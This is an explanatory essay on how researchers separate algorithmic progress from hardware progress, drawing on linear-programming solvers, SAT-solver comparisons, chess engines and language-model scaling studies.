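# Measuring algorithmic progress in speech recognition, translation, game playing and other AI tasks

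## Why better results are harder to measure than faster ones

Algorithmic progress is improvement in a computer program's performance that comes from better methods rather than from faster machines, more computation or (where researchers can separate it out) more data. Methods and machines improve together, so forecasters need to know how much each contributes to predict how fast computers will get better at a task. For some problems, researchers can measure algorithmic progress simply by running the old and new programs on the same machine and comparing the times. Timing is not enough for speech transcription, translation or game playing, where progress also means better results.

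The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advises the White House, described this difficulty in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a review of federally funded computing research. In a sidebar on page 71, "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", the council argued that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Moore's law is the 1965 prediction that the density of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every one to two years. The council's main example was a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. It gave no figure for speech recognition, translation, chess or logistics planning. The council wrote that the algorithms for these tasks had "evolved remarkably" over a decade, but that the improvement was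 difficult to quantify because "it is as much in the realm of quality as of execution time".

A list of numbers has only one correct order, so two sorting methods return the same result and can be compared by computation alone. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses this case as a contrast with machine learning. Quicksort needs, on average, a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* to sort *n* items, while many other methods need a number proportional to *n*². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps against a trillion, a 50,000-fold difference. For a thousand items, the difference is only about a hundredfold. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the length of the list, but it is definite for each length.

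A chess program or a speech transcriber can produce a result however much time it is given. A chess program can move after a tenth of a second, but it will probably choose a better move if it has an hour. Suppose transcriber A makes eight errors per hundred words and takes one minute, while transcriber B makes six and takes three minutes. We can't tell which method is better from these figures without also running A for longer, because A might get down to six errors in three minutes too, in which case B is no advance.

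Hernandez and Brown point out that researchers report results in units that cannot be converted into one another, and that equal gains on one scale are not necessarily equal achievements. Raising accuracy from 89 to 94 percent cuts errors by a little under half, while raising it from 94.99 to 99.99 percent, also a gain of five points, cuts them by a factor of 501.

### Savings, better results and new abilities

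How long a program takes depends on the machine, so researchers often count *compute* instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). A program that learns from examples uses *training compute* once, to produce the learned system, and *running compute* each time the finished system does something, such as transcribing a minute of speech or making a move in a game. A new method may reduce one but increase the other, so an investigator has to choose which to measure. Hernandez and Brown counted training compute because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about what those systems cost to run.

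A method's *scaling curve* shows the quality it reaches with different amounts of compute. A better method can reach the same quality with less compute, or higher quality with the same compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho explains that these can be two views of the same change. When the old method's curve is a rising line and the new method's is the same line shifted to the left, the horizontal gap between them is the compute saved and the vertical gap is the quality gained. If the shift is a factor of ten, a developer can match the old method's results with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute and get the results the old method would have reached with ten times as much.

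Sometimes a new method does something that no earlier program could do with any feasible amount of compute, and comparing two neighboring scaling curves no longer helps. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, an early game-learning system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, the later program built for that game. They guess that this could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more. For brute-force search, an even older method, the factor would be astronomical. They recommend showing the whole scaling curve in such cases, because a single number may not mean much. They also think that these first-time achievements probably account for more progress than the savings anyone has observed, so measured savings would underestimate progress.

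Other changes are hard to convert into efficiency gains for a different reason. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sorts advances in large language models into five groups and describes one as "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That group includes training on human feedback, reasoning at length before answering, handling images as well as text, and using tools. The post treats these advances as clearly important, but not as more efficient ways of doing what earlier models did.

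### Pricing quality in compute

Researchers usually quantify a better result by estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to achieve it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define this measure as the *compute-equivalent gain* in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Two models, one with the improvement and one without, are each trained on an amount of compute *C* and scored. If the unimproved model would need an estimated compute *C′* to reach the improved model's higher score, the gain is *C′* divided by *C*.

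Researchers could often get only a lower bound on the gain from an improvement. If a model with the improvement beats one without it that used ten times the training compute, the improvement is equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in training compute.

The measured gain depends on the estimate of *C′*, which in turn depends on the old method's scaling curve. Suppose an old transcriber gets ten words in a hundred wrong, and a new one, on the same compute, gets five wrong. If the old method's error falls as a power of compute, so that error = *k* × *C*^(−*a*) for some constants *k* and *a*, then halving its error takes 2^(1/*a*) times the compute. That is 2⁵, or 32 times, if *a* = 0.2, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times, if *a* = 0.1. The user gets the same improvement either way, but it counts as a 32-fold or a 1,024-fold gain depending on how well the old method would have responded to more compute.

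The old method needs even more compute if its error has a floor, a level it approaches but never goes below. More compute shrinks only the part of the error above the floor. With a floor of 4 percent, the old transcriber has to cut that part from six percentage points to one, which at *a* = 0.2 takes 6⁵, or 7,776, times the compute.

| How the old method's error falls | Compute it needs to go from 10% to 5% errors |
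|---|---|
| As compute to the power −0.2 | 32 times as much |
| As compute to the power −0.1 | 1,024 times as much |
| To the power −0.2, toward a floor of 4% | 7,776 times as much |
| To the power −0.2, toward a floor of 5% | No amount is enough |

Floors are also hard to detect when the error is still well above them. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the error of the method with the 4 percent floor would fall from 10 to about 7.8 percent. A power law with an exponent of about −0.109 and no floor fits that range to within a tenth of a percentage point, but extrapolating it would give a gain of a little under 600 instead of the true 7,776.

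The invented exponents are close to real ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on varying amounts of compute, using both the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it displaced. They found that prediction error above an estimated floor fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the error above that floor would thus take about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. A margin of error of only 0.001 in the LSTM's exponent means that its figure could be anywhere between 27,000 and 36,000.

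When two methods have curves of different steepness, it also matters which result one decides to match. Let the old transcriber's error fall with the power −0.1 and the new one's with −0.2. To match the new method's 5 percent, the old method needs 1,024 times the compute. To match the old method's 10 percent, the new method needs one thirty-second of it. So the gain is 1,024 or 32, for the same pair of programs, and neither figure is a mistake. (If the curves were parallel, the two would agree.)

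Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by defining the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), such that the new method with *C*/*f*(*C*) compute does as well as the old one with *C*. In the example, *f* is 32 at the present budget and rises to 1,024 at a budget 1,024 times larger. An improvement that behaves like this is called a *scale-dependent improvement*. *f* may be undefined if the old method levels off below the score in question. Davidson and colleagues add that their measure is always relative to a family of models. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore of little use unless the old method and the level of compute are given with it.

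### Subtracting the machine

For much of the history of computing there are no scaling curves, only yearly records of how well the best programs did. Researchers then commonly subtract the estimated effect of more compute from the total improvement and credit the remainder, the *residual*, to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Solow residual in economics, the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. In the simplest version, a system's capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so efficiency is capability divided by compute.

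Any error in the estimated effect of hardware carries over to the residual, the part of the gain credited to algorithms. Suppose a game program gains 500 rating points in ten years while computers double in speed five times. If each doubling is worth 50 points, hardware explains 250 points and the other 250 are credited to algorithms. If each doubling is worth 70 points, the residual is 150, and if each is worth 30, it is 350. The residual also includes gains from better training data unless someone accounts for them separately, and Ho suspects that much of the apparent algorithmic progress in language models comes from better data.

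Some improvements are hard to classify as progress in either algorithms or compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips do useful work at 60 percent of their peak rate. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40 percent until clever programming restores it. The programmers have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but an analyst who credits that gain to algorithms and also counts the new chips as a proportional increase in compute has counted the gain twice.

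These measurements can go wrong in many ways, so wide disagreement is expected. Ho collected estimates for the early, text-prediction stage of training language models, and their error bars together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace made the first broad attempt to collect such data while she was a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI wanted evidence on how fast AI might advance once software could improve itself, and the history of past algorithms seemed a reasonable source. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) covered solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle), game playing (chess and Go), the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (mainly planning and scheduling), and machine learning, which included transcription and translation.

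Grace's report gathers existing competition results, rating lists, published benchmarks, software makers' own tests and slides from talks. Grace did not run new contests between old and new programs, and called the report "a collection of first glances". It deals mostly with outputs, because inputs such as researchers' time are harder to measure. Where the records did not hold hardware constant, Grace planned to use the subtraction just described, assuming that developers used roughly the best machines of their day. According to Hernandez and Brown, Grace did this for chess and Go by estimating from the literature how much a doubling of hardware improved play, then attributing to software any improvement that Moore's law did not explain.

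The overall finding was that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Progress also tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over the years.

This range has been widely repeated, but it rests mainly on chess, Go and the physics simulations, where the estimated contributions of hardware and software were roughly equal. Grace could not say how much of the progress in factoring was due to hardware. For machine learning, the report gives no split and notes only that percentage accuracy was improving by ever smaller steps in many areas. So of the three AI tasks that PCAST had named, the first broad survey separated hardware from algorithms for chess but not for speech recognition or translation. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the range "with low confidence", without re-examining the question, and noted that machine learning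 seemed to have sped up since 2013.

One weakness Grace acknowledged is selection. People notice and write about the problems on which progress is unusually fast, and some have a motive for doing so. The physics figures, for example, came from a report that argued for more support for large simulations. Grace also included the production-planning example from PCAST's sidebar, commenting that its source very likely chose it to show large speedups. The effect is visible in the data on logic solvers, where surveys that picked their problems after the fact found much faster progress than the competitions did. Grace therefore recommended treating many of the estimates as optimistic, and trusting results from competitions and from problems singled out early more than retrospective analyses. The choice of domains may also be biased. One commenter on MIRI's announcement of the report, also titled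 *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought the problems had been picked to "start under the streetlight", largely because their data was easy to obtain.

The other warning is that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Grace's example was voice recognition, where it is easier to test a recognizer in specific circumstances than to measure how wide a range of circumstances it works well in, weighted by how often people would want to use it in each. If so, progress on well-defined scores will tend to overstate the progress people care about. Ho raises the same worry about present-day language models, which developers can tune to do well on standard tests, but thinks it should make us only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because the models do generalize to some extent.

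Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on how it is measured. Grace noted that as a chess program gets faster, the number of positions it examines, the number of moves it looks ahead and its playing strength grow at different rates. In translation, a percentage point gained near 90 percent accuracy arguably makes the software more useful than a point gained near 30 percent does, so gains in usefulness may not slow when gains in accuracy do.

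Grace suggested, as one next step, obtaining historical algorithms and running them on modern hardware, which would give more reliable data and make it possible to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of better hardware. Someone had already done this for the commercial programs that solve planning problems.

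## Linear programming and logic solvers: progress measured in time

PCAST contrasted the AI tasks with linear programming, where researchers can measure progress by solving time. Solving a linear program means finding the values of a set of variables, such as how much of each product a factory should make, that give the lowest cost or the highest profit. The cost or profit and the limits, such as machine hours and raw materials, must be expressed as weighted sums of the variables.

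The production-planning example in PCAST's sidebar came from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin. The model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003. The 43-million-fold speedup is the number of minutes in 82 years (82 × 365.25 × 24 × 60). Grötschel credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. The factors multiply because faster processors shorten each step and better algorithms reduce the number of steps.

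Nobody seems to have run the model on a 1988 computer. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), a set of slides, shows timings for what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In 2002, Robert Bixby, a developer of the commercial solver CPLEX, ran its first version, from 1988, on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same type of computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

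The algorithmic factor was therefore measured, but the 82 years appear to come from multiplying 29.8 days by an estimated 1,000-fold processor speedup, which gives 81.6 years. A computer from 1988 probably could not have held the model in memory. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, mention that a machine with 512 megabytes of memory, which Bixby and others used in 1999, could handle at most about 1.7 million variables.

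The split works because the model, like a sorting task, has one correct result, a lowest cost that a solver can prove it has reached. The 1988 program also still ran on a 2002 computer, so Bixby could hold the machine fixed and change only the software. One could also keep the software and change the machine. "Algorithms" has a broad meaning here. According to Bixby's slides, the method was still the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying it out.

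### From one model to 1,852

Grötschel's model is one example, chosen after the fact. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, summarizes a wider test of linear programs covering 1988 to 2004, in which algorithms contributed a speedup of 3,300 times and machines 1,600 times. The algorithms' factor was therefore about twice the machines' factor, compared with 43 times for Grötschel's model. Bixby also reports that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004.

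A larger test covered mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a number of trucks. These are much harder because a solver usually has to search a branching tree of cases and solve a linear program at each branch. In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 real-world models, using identical computers and stopping each run after 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours). For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby took the models that at least one of the two had solved and averaged the newer version's speedups on them. Multiplying these averages gave a total speedup of 29,530 times. This is apparently the source of the 30,000-fold improvement in mixed-integer programming that PCAST also cited.

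A single release in 1998 brought more than a tenfold gain, when the developers worked through some thirty years of published ideas that commercial programs had mostly ignored. So the timing of the gains reflects when a company adopted the ideas, which could be decades after mathematicians had them.

Comparing the first and last versions directly gives a much smaller speedup. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi in which the 2007 version was on average only 67.9 times faster than the 1991 version on 1,734 models. One reason may be the time limit. On a set of 1,852 models, the old version solved 15.0 percent within 30,000 seconds and the new one solved 67.1 percent. If an unfinished run counts as 30,000 seconds, a model that the new version solves in 300 seconds can show at most a hundredfold speedup, however long the old version would have needed, so a direct comparison understates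 progress. Bixby's chain of small steps avoids much of this problem but introduces another, because each step uses a different set of models. The later steps include hard models that the early versions could not solve, and multiplying the steps treats those gains as if they applied to every model.

The choice between the two methods can decide whether hardware or software improved more. Bixby's slides extend the chain with Gurobi, a newer solver, to a factor of over 1.1 million since 1991. Bixby calculates that then-current software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a then-current machine, which implies that machines had become roughly 2,800 times faster. With Lodi's 67.9 in place of 29,530, the two combinations would be about equally fast. In the lecture *Optimization and OR*, Grötschel (2024) used Bixby's latest version of the chain, which had reached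 a factor of 6.4 million by 2023.

### Problems the old solvers could not finish

Koch and colleagues ran the best commercial solvers from around 2001 and the best from around 2020 on the same modern computer, using whichever solver was fastest on each problem. To estimate the effect of hardware, they also ran an old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern machine. The modern machine was 21 times faster on average, but the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the problem.

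On problems that both the older and newer solvers could solve within 24 hours, algorithms had become about nine times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Over these two decades, hardware contributed more than algorithms to the speedup for linear programs, but less for mixed-integer programs. The 50-fold gain amounts to 22 percent a year, though this estimate may be somewhat too high because developers had tuned the newer solvers on the same public problem collections.

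But the 50-fold figure covers only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems. In the most recent collection, of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for them (the geometric mean was 104 seconds). Koch and colleagues show that one can get almost any speed-up by changing how these failures count:

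| How an unfinished run counts | Resulting "speed-up" on the 240 problems |
|---|---|
| As the time limit, 1 hour | 37 |
| As the time limit, 24 hours | 335 |
| As ten times the 24-hour limit | 1,647 |
| As a hundred times the 24-hour limit | 8,125 |

The solvers and problems are the same in every row, so Koch and colleagues report the 50-fold gain separately from the 149 newly solvable problems. They consider the newly solvable problems more impressive.

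Faster computers would not have helped the old solvers much with these problems. The solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 of them, so a machine twelve times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit.

### The time leap challenge

The most complete comparison that swaps old and new hardware and software comes from Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver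 had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem, and its score was the number of problems it solved out of 200.

| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| **1999 computer** | 53 on average (37 to 73); 87 solved by at least one | 94 on average (77 to 106); 124 solved by at least one |
| **2019 computer** | 80 on average (71 to 93); 124 solved by at least one | 191 on average (188 to 195); 198 solved by at least one |

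The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average, but each team solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues saw no clear winner and concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

The four combinations also show that the total gain can't be divided neatly between the computer and the solvers. The new computer alone added 27 problems to the average and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. The new solvers therefore added 111 problems when run on the new computer. Their contribution could grow this way even if the two speed-ups multiplied perfectly, because the count depends on how many problems lie just beyond the time limit.

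The individual results are harder to explain that way. Moving to the new computer raised Grasp's score only from 73 to 76, but raised siege's from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which had won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, four more than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. If so, some of the apparent algorithmic progress occurs only on the hardware the software was written for.

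They also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had programmed several generations of methods in a uniform style, without special tricks for particular hardware. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a method from the skill of its programmers. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's basic backtracking solver, which tries assignments and retreats from dead ends, solved 4 problems. The version with clause learning, which derives a new rule from each dead end to avoid repeating it, solved 98. When another program simplified the problems first, they solved 45 and 104. All six solvers in the main contest already used clause learning, so its results leave out most of the gain from that idea.

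The comparison probably also leaves out other gains. Fichte and colleagues avoided the very large problems of recent competitions because the old computer could not have run them. They also had difficulty finding old software that worked, and compare the search to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege seems to be lost, and they could not get BerkMin, another successful early solver, to run on a modern system.

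### Timeouts and problem size

When an old solver runs out of time, its record gives only a lower bound on the speed-up. Grace reprinted SAT timings collected by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher. One problem went unsolved within the 3,000-second limit in 1994, 1996 and 1998, then took 2.9 seconds in 2001. Solvers had become at least 1,000 times faster on it, but the true figure could be a million. Another problem exceeded the limit in all four years, so we can't tell whether solvers had improved on it. Times can also become too short to measure. A third problem went from over 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 1996, and then to a recorded zero. Marques-Silva had picked the problems to illustrate fast progress. It is also unclear which computers produced the times, so some of the gains may be due to hardware.

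The rate of progress also depends on how hard the problems are. Grace compared the best times on industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. Solution times fell by 9 percent a year for problems that initially took less than a second, 14 percent for those that took between one and 100 seconds, and 24 percent for longer ones. The overall average therefore depends on the organizers' mix of easy and hard problems.

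In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected that PCAST had supported a general claim with a single example. They looked at 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms that exactly solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they worked out how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, and how much each new algorithm reduced that number. They then compared the yearly improvement with that of computer chips for the 110 families where this was possible.

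| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time method with one whose number of steps grows much more slowly as problems get larger. Within a family, the gain can also depend on problem size. Advances in nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, yield a 15-fold gain for 100 items and about a 4-million-fold gain for 100 million.

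These figures come from counting steps on paper, which can miss practical progress. A faster implementation of the simplex algorithm leaves its worst case unchanged, so the 43,000-fold gain in Grötschel's example would not be counted. The method can also count advances that nobody uses, such as matrix-multiplication algorithms that are faster in theory but have too much overhead to be practical. Sherry and Thompson checked for such overhead in the 65 percent of families where they could reconstruct the actual number of steps, and found that it made almost no difference. They excluded benchmarks such as chess ratings from the survey because those tasks lack either a mathematically defined problem or a verifiably optimal answer.

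## Chess: running old and new programs on old and new hardware

In most chess positions nobody can prove which move is best, but every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so one can compare programs by their results. The usual scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human players. It predicts the score of a match from the difference *d* between the two players' ratings, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point:

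expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 100 points above the opponent should score 64 percent. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 91 percent, ten times the opponent's. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional 120 points doubles the ratio between the two players' expected scores. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 to every program's rating on a list would not change them. A program rated 3,000 on one list may therefore be stronger or weaker than a program rated 3,000 on another.

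Of the AI tasks that PCAST named, chess is the easiest to measure. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), a group of hobbyists, has records of more than 155,000 games going back to 2 MHz machines from 1984. Many old programs still run, and a tester can have them play thousands of games against new ones without supervision. The tester doesn't need an old computer, since giving a program less time per move has much the same effect as running it on a slower machine.

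### Fifty points a year

Grace found that chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware accounted for roughly half of this. The first figure is fairly well supported. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, and a 1994 estimate by L. Stephen Coles put the gain since 1960 at about 40 points a year.

The estimate of one half is much less certain, because it depends on how many rating points a program gains from a faster computer. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of the program Belle play each other, identical except for how many moves they looked ahead. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. The computer chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper requires a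 computer six times as fast. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 77 points per doubling of speed. Levy and Newborn also noted that the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each level gained through hardware between 1978 and 1989, which would mean that software had hardly improved in eleven years. Grace thought this implausible. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

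Grace also collected lower estimates, of 30 to 60 points for doubling the number of processors and from almost nothing to 60 for doubling processor speed. If computers double in speed every two years, a doubling worth 50 points contributes 25 points a year, half of the total annual gain. Hardware's share would be 77 percent at 77 points per doubling and 30 percent at 30 points.

Rating lists don't always keep the hardware fixed, either. In 2008 the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead on the list. The top rating jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, and we can't tell from the list alone how much of the jump came from each change.

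Grace separated the effects of hardware and software by comparing the Swedish list with two others. Those lists also showed a large jump when the new Rybka appeared, though they had not changed their computers, so at least part of the improvement was in the software. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when its computers changed. The Swedish jump was larger than the others by roughly the same amount, so 120 points is a fair estimate of the hardware's effect. But the other lists have problems too. One cut the ratings of all its top programs by around 200 points in 2012, presumably because its organizers had changed their method.

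In a later forum thread, *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, Kai Laskos and Ed Schröder compared leading programs from 1987, 1994, 2002, 2009 and 2017. Ratings rose by 1,230 points, from 2,070 to 3,300 on the scale used for human players. The gains from hardware over the four intervals were 150, 300, 100 and 70 points, a total of 620, so hardware again seems to account for about half of the improvement.

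But the two totals appear to be in different units. Games between computers exaggerate differences in strength, so Laskos multiplied computer points by 0.66 to convert them to human points. Laskos put the software gain at 1,250 computer points. Adding the 620 for hardware and multiplying by 0.66 gives 1,234, almost exactly the observed rise, so the 620 must be in computer points as well. Hardware then accounts for 620 of the 1,870 computer points, or one third.

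### Christiano's two matches

Grace's method treats a program as equally good on any computer, but programmers write for the computers they have. A modern program may rely on techniques that help only after it has examined millions of positions, and such a program would have had little advantage on a computer from 1990. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore divided progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much faster AI might improve if far more effort went into software, and only the first factor is directly relevant to that question.

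Christiano proposed two matches between a leading old program and a leading new one, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well:

1. The old program runs on the hardware of its day. How little compute does the new program need to beat it?
2. The new program runs on the hardware of its day. How much compute does the old program need to beat it?

Suppose the new program wins the first match with 1 percent of the old hardware's compute, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute to compete in the second. The software has then become 100 times more efficient at the task the old programmers were working on. On the new hardware it is 10,000 times more efficient, and the extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues describe this kind of scale-dependent improvement for language models, and the two matches measure it in chess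 at two scales. The first match probably understates progress somewhat, because few people still try to write the best possible program for a very small computer.

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already done something close to the first match for *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020). Hippke had Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of a free program that has been among the strongest for over a decade, play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke limited the number of positions it could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which computer would have managed that number in a tournament game. Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 points, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second, which is slightly below the 70 million that a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor from 1994 manages.

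In 1997, Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. With newer software, an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten him in 1994. Hippke estimated the total advantage of the newer software at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on still slower machines from the era of the 386 processor because, according to Hippke, no algorithm can do much on a very slow computer.

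Hippke extrapolated to the 486 rather than running the programs on one, and estimated that the compute figures were off by perhaps 20 percent, which is small next to an effect of a factor of 100 or more. Memory is a bigger concern, because Hippke left it at a modern size. Laskos made a similar extrapolation and estimated that Stockfish 8 would examine about 600,000 positions per move on the 1987 computer Mephisto Roma and play at least as well as Kasparov. That is seven years earlier than Hippke's 486. Others in the thread objected that machines of that time had too little memory for modern methods. Laskos also found that Stockfish needs to examine only about 1,000 positions per move to equal the Mephisto Roma's own program, which probably examined hundreds of thousands. If a position takes both programs about the same work, the software had become several hundred times more efficient even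 at the 1987 level of play.

For the second match, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), Hippke first wanted to use a 1997 version of the program Fritz, but could not connect it to modern testing software. Schröder had adapted the old program Rebel 6, so Hippke used that instead. Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played overnight against a modern Stockfish.

A score of zero gives only a lower limit on the gap. By the Elo formula, a player 1,130 points behind should get about 1.5 points from 1,000 games, or three draws. A score of zero would be unlikely if the gap were much smaller, but unsurprising if it were 1,300 or 3,000. A logic solver that runs out of time presents the same problem. Slowing Stockfish down until Rebel could compete would have given a number, but one for the first match. Hippke was on vacation without a good computer, and turned to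 programs closer in strength.

Hippke found that Stockfish 3, released in 2013, needed 32 times as much compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13, released in 2021. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less. More recently, in *Young test shows AMAZING Stockfish progress*, Jouni Uski matched Stockfish 8 on 64 processor threads against a development version of Stockfish 18 on one. The new version led 12–0 with an hour for 60 moves. This suggests that the compute factor for these versions is large, although twelve games is a small sample and 64 threads do not search 64 times as well as one.

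### Dividing the gain

Hippke also estimated how much of the progress between 2013 and 2021 was due to compute. Over that period, the speed of a good desktop processor rose from 10 million to 78 million positions per second, a factor of about eight. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's strength by 189 points. The gap between versions 3 and 13 was 379 points on the independent CCRL list, where many programs play each other, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play only against other versions, which is known to inflate differences. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that compute accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the progress and algorithms for 50 to 70 percent.

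But both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress, and the gain from faster computers has to be added. The total on the independent list is therefore nearer 379 + 189 = 568 points, and compute's share is a third. In an earlier comment on Christiano's post, Hippke had also added the hardware and software gains before working out the shares, and his rougher estimate was about 70 percent for algorithms.

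The better software was equivalent to a 32-fold increase in compute, or five doublings, and the better hardware gave an eightfold increase, or three doublings. Hardware therefore accounts for three of the eight doublings.

| Calculation | Software | Compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippke, independent list | – | 189 of 379 points | 50% |
| Hippke, self-play | – | 189 of 631 points | 30% |
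| Independent list, gains added | 379 points | 189 points | 33% |
| Self-play, gains added | 631 points | 189 points | 23% |
| Doublings of compute | 5 | 3 | 38% |

The measurements also don't fit together well. If three doublings gained Stockfish 3 only 189 points, the last two, which brought it level with Stockfish 13, must have closed the rest of the gap. They would have gained 95 points each on the independent list's scale or 221 each on the self-play scale, although each doubling normally gains less than the one before. At least one of the figures must therefore be on a different scale, most likely the self-play gap. I would not put much weight on the difference between 33 and 38 percent.

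The shares can also depend on which change comes first. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the Stockfish project, includes matches that can be used to check this. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 with about 10 seconds per game for each side, with 60 seconds each, and with 10 seconds against Stockfish 14's 60. Test games start from prepared opening positions, which were balanced in one set of matches.

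With 10 seconds each, the new version was 108 points stronger. When the old version had 60 seconds against 10, it came out 5 points ahead, so six times the compute was worth about 113 points to it. With 60 seconds each, the new version led by 72. Going from the old version with 10 seconds to the new one with 60 thus gained about 185 points in all, and one can get there by two routes:

| Openings | Order | Gain from compute | Gain from software | Compute's share |
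|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Compute first | 113 | 72 | 61% |
| Balanced | Software first | 76 | 108 | 41% |
| One-sided | Compute first | 158 | 164 | 49% |
| One-sided | Software first | 157 | 165 | 49% |

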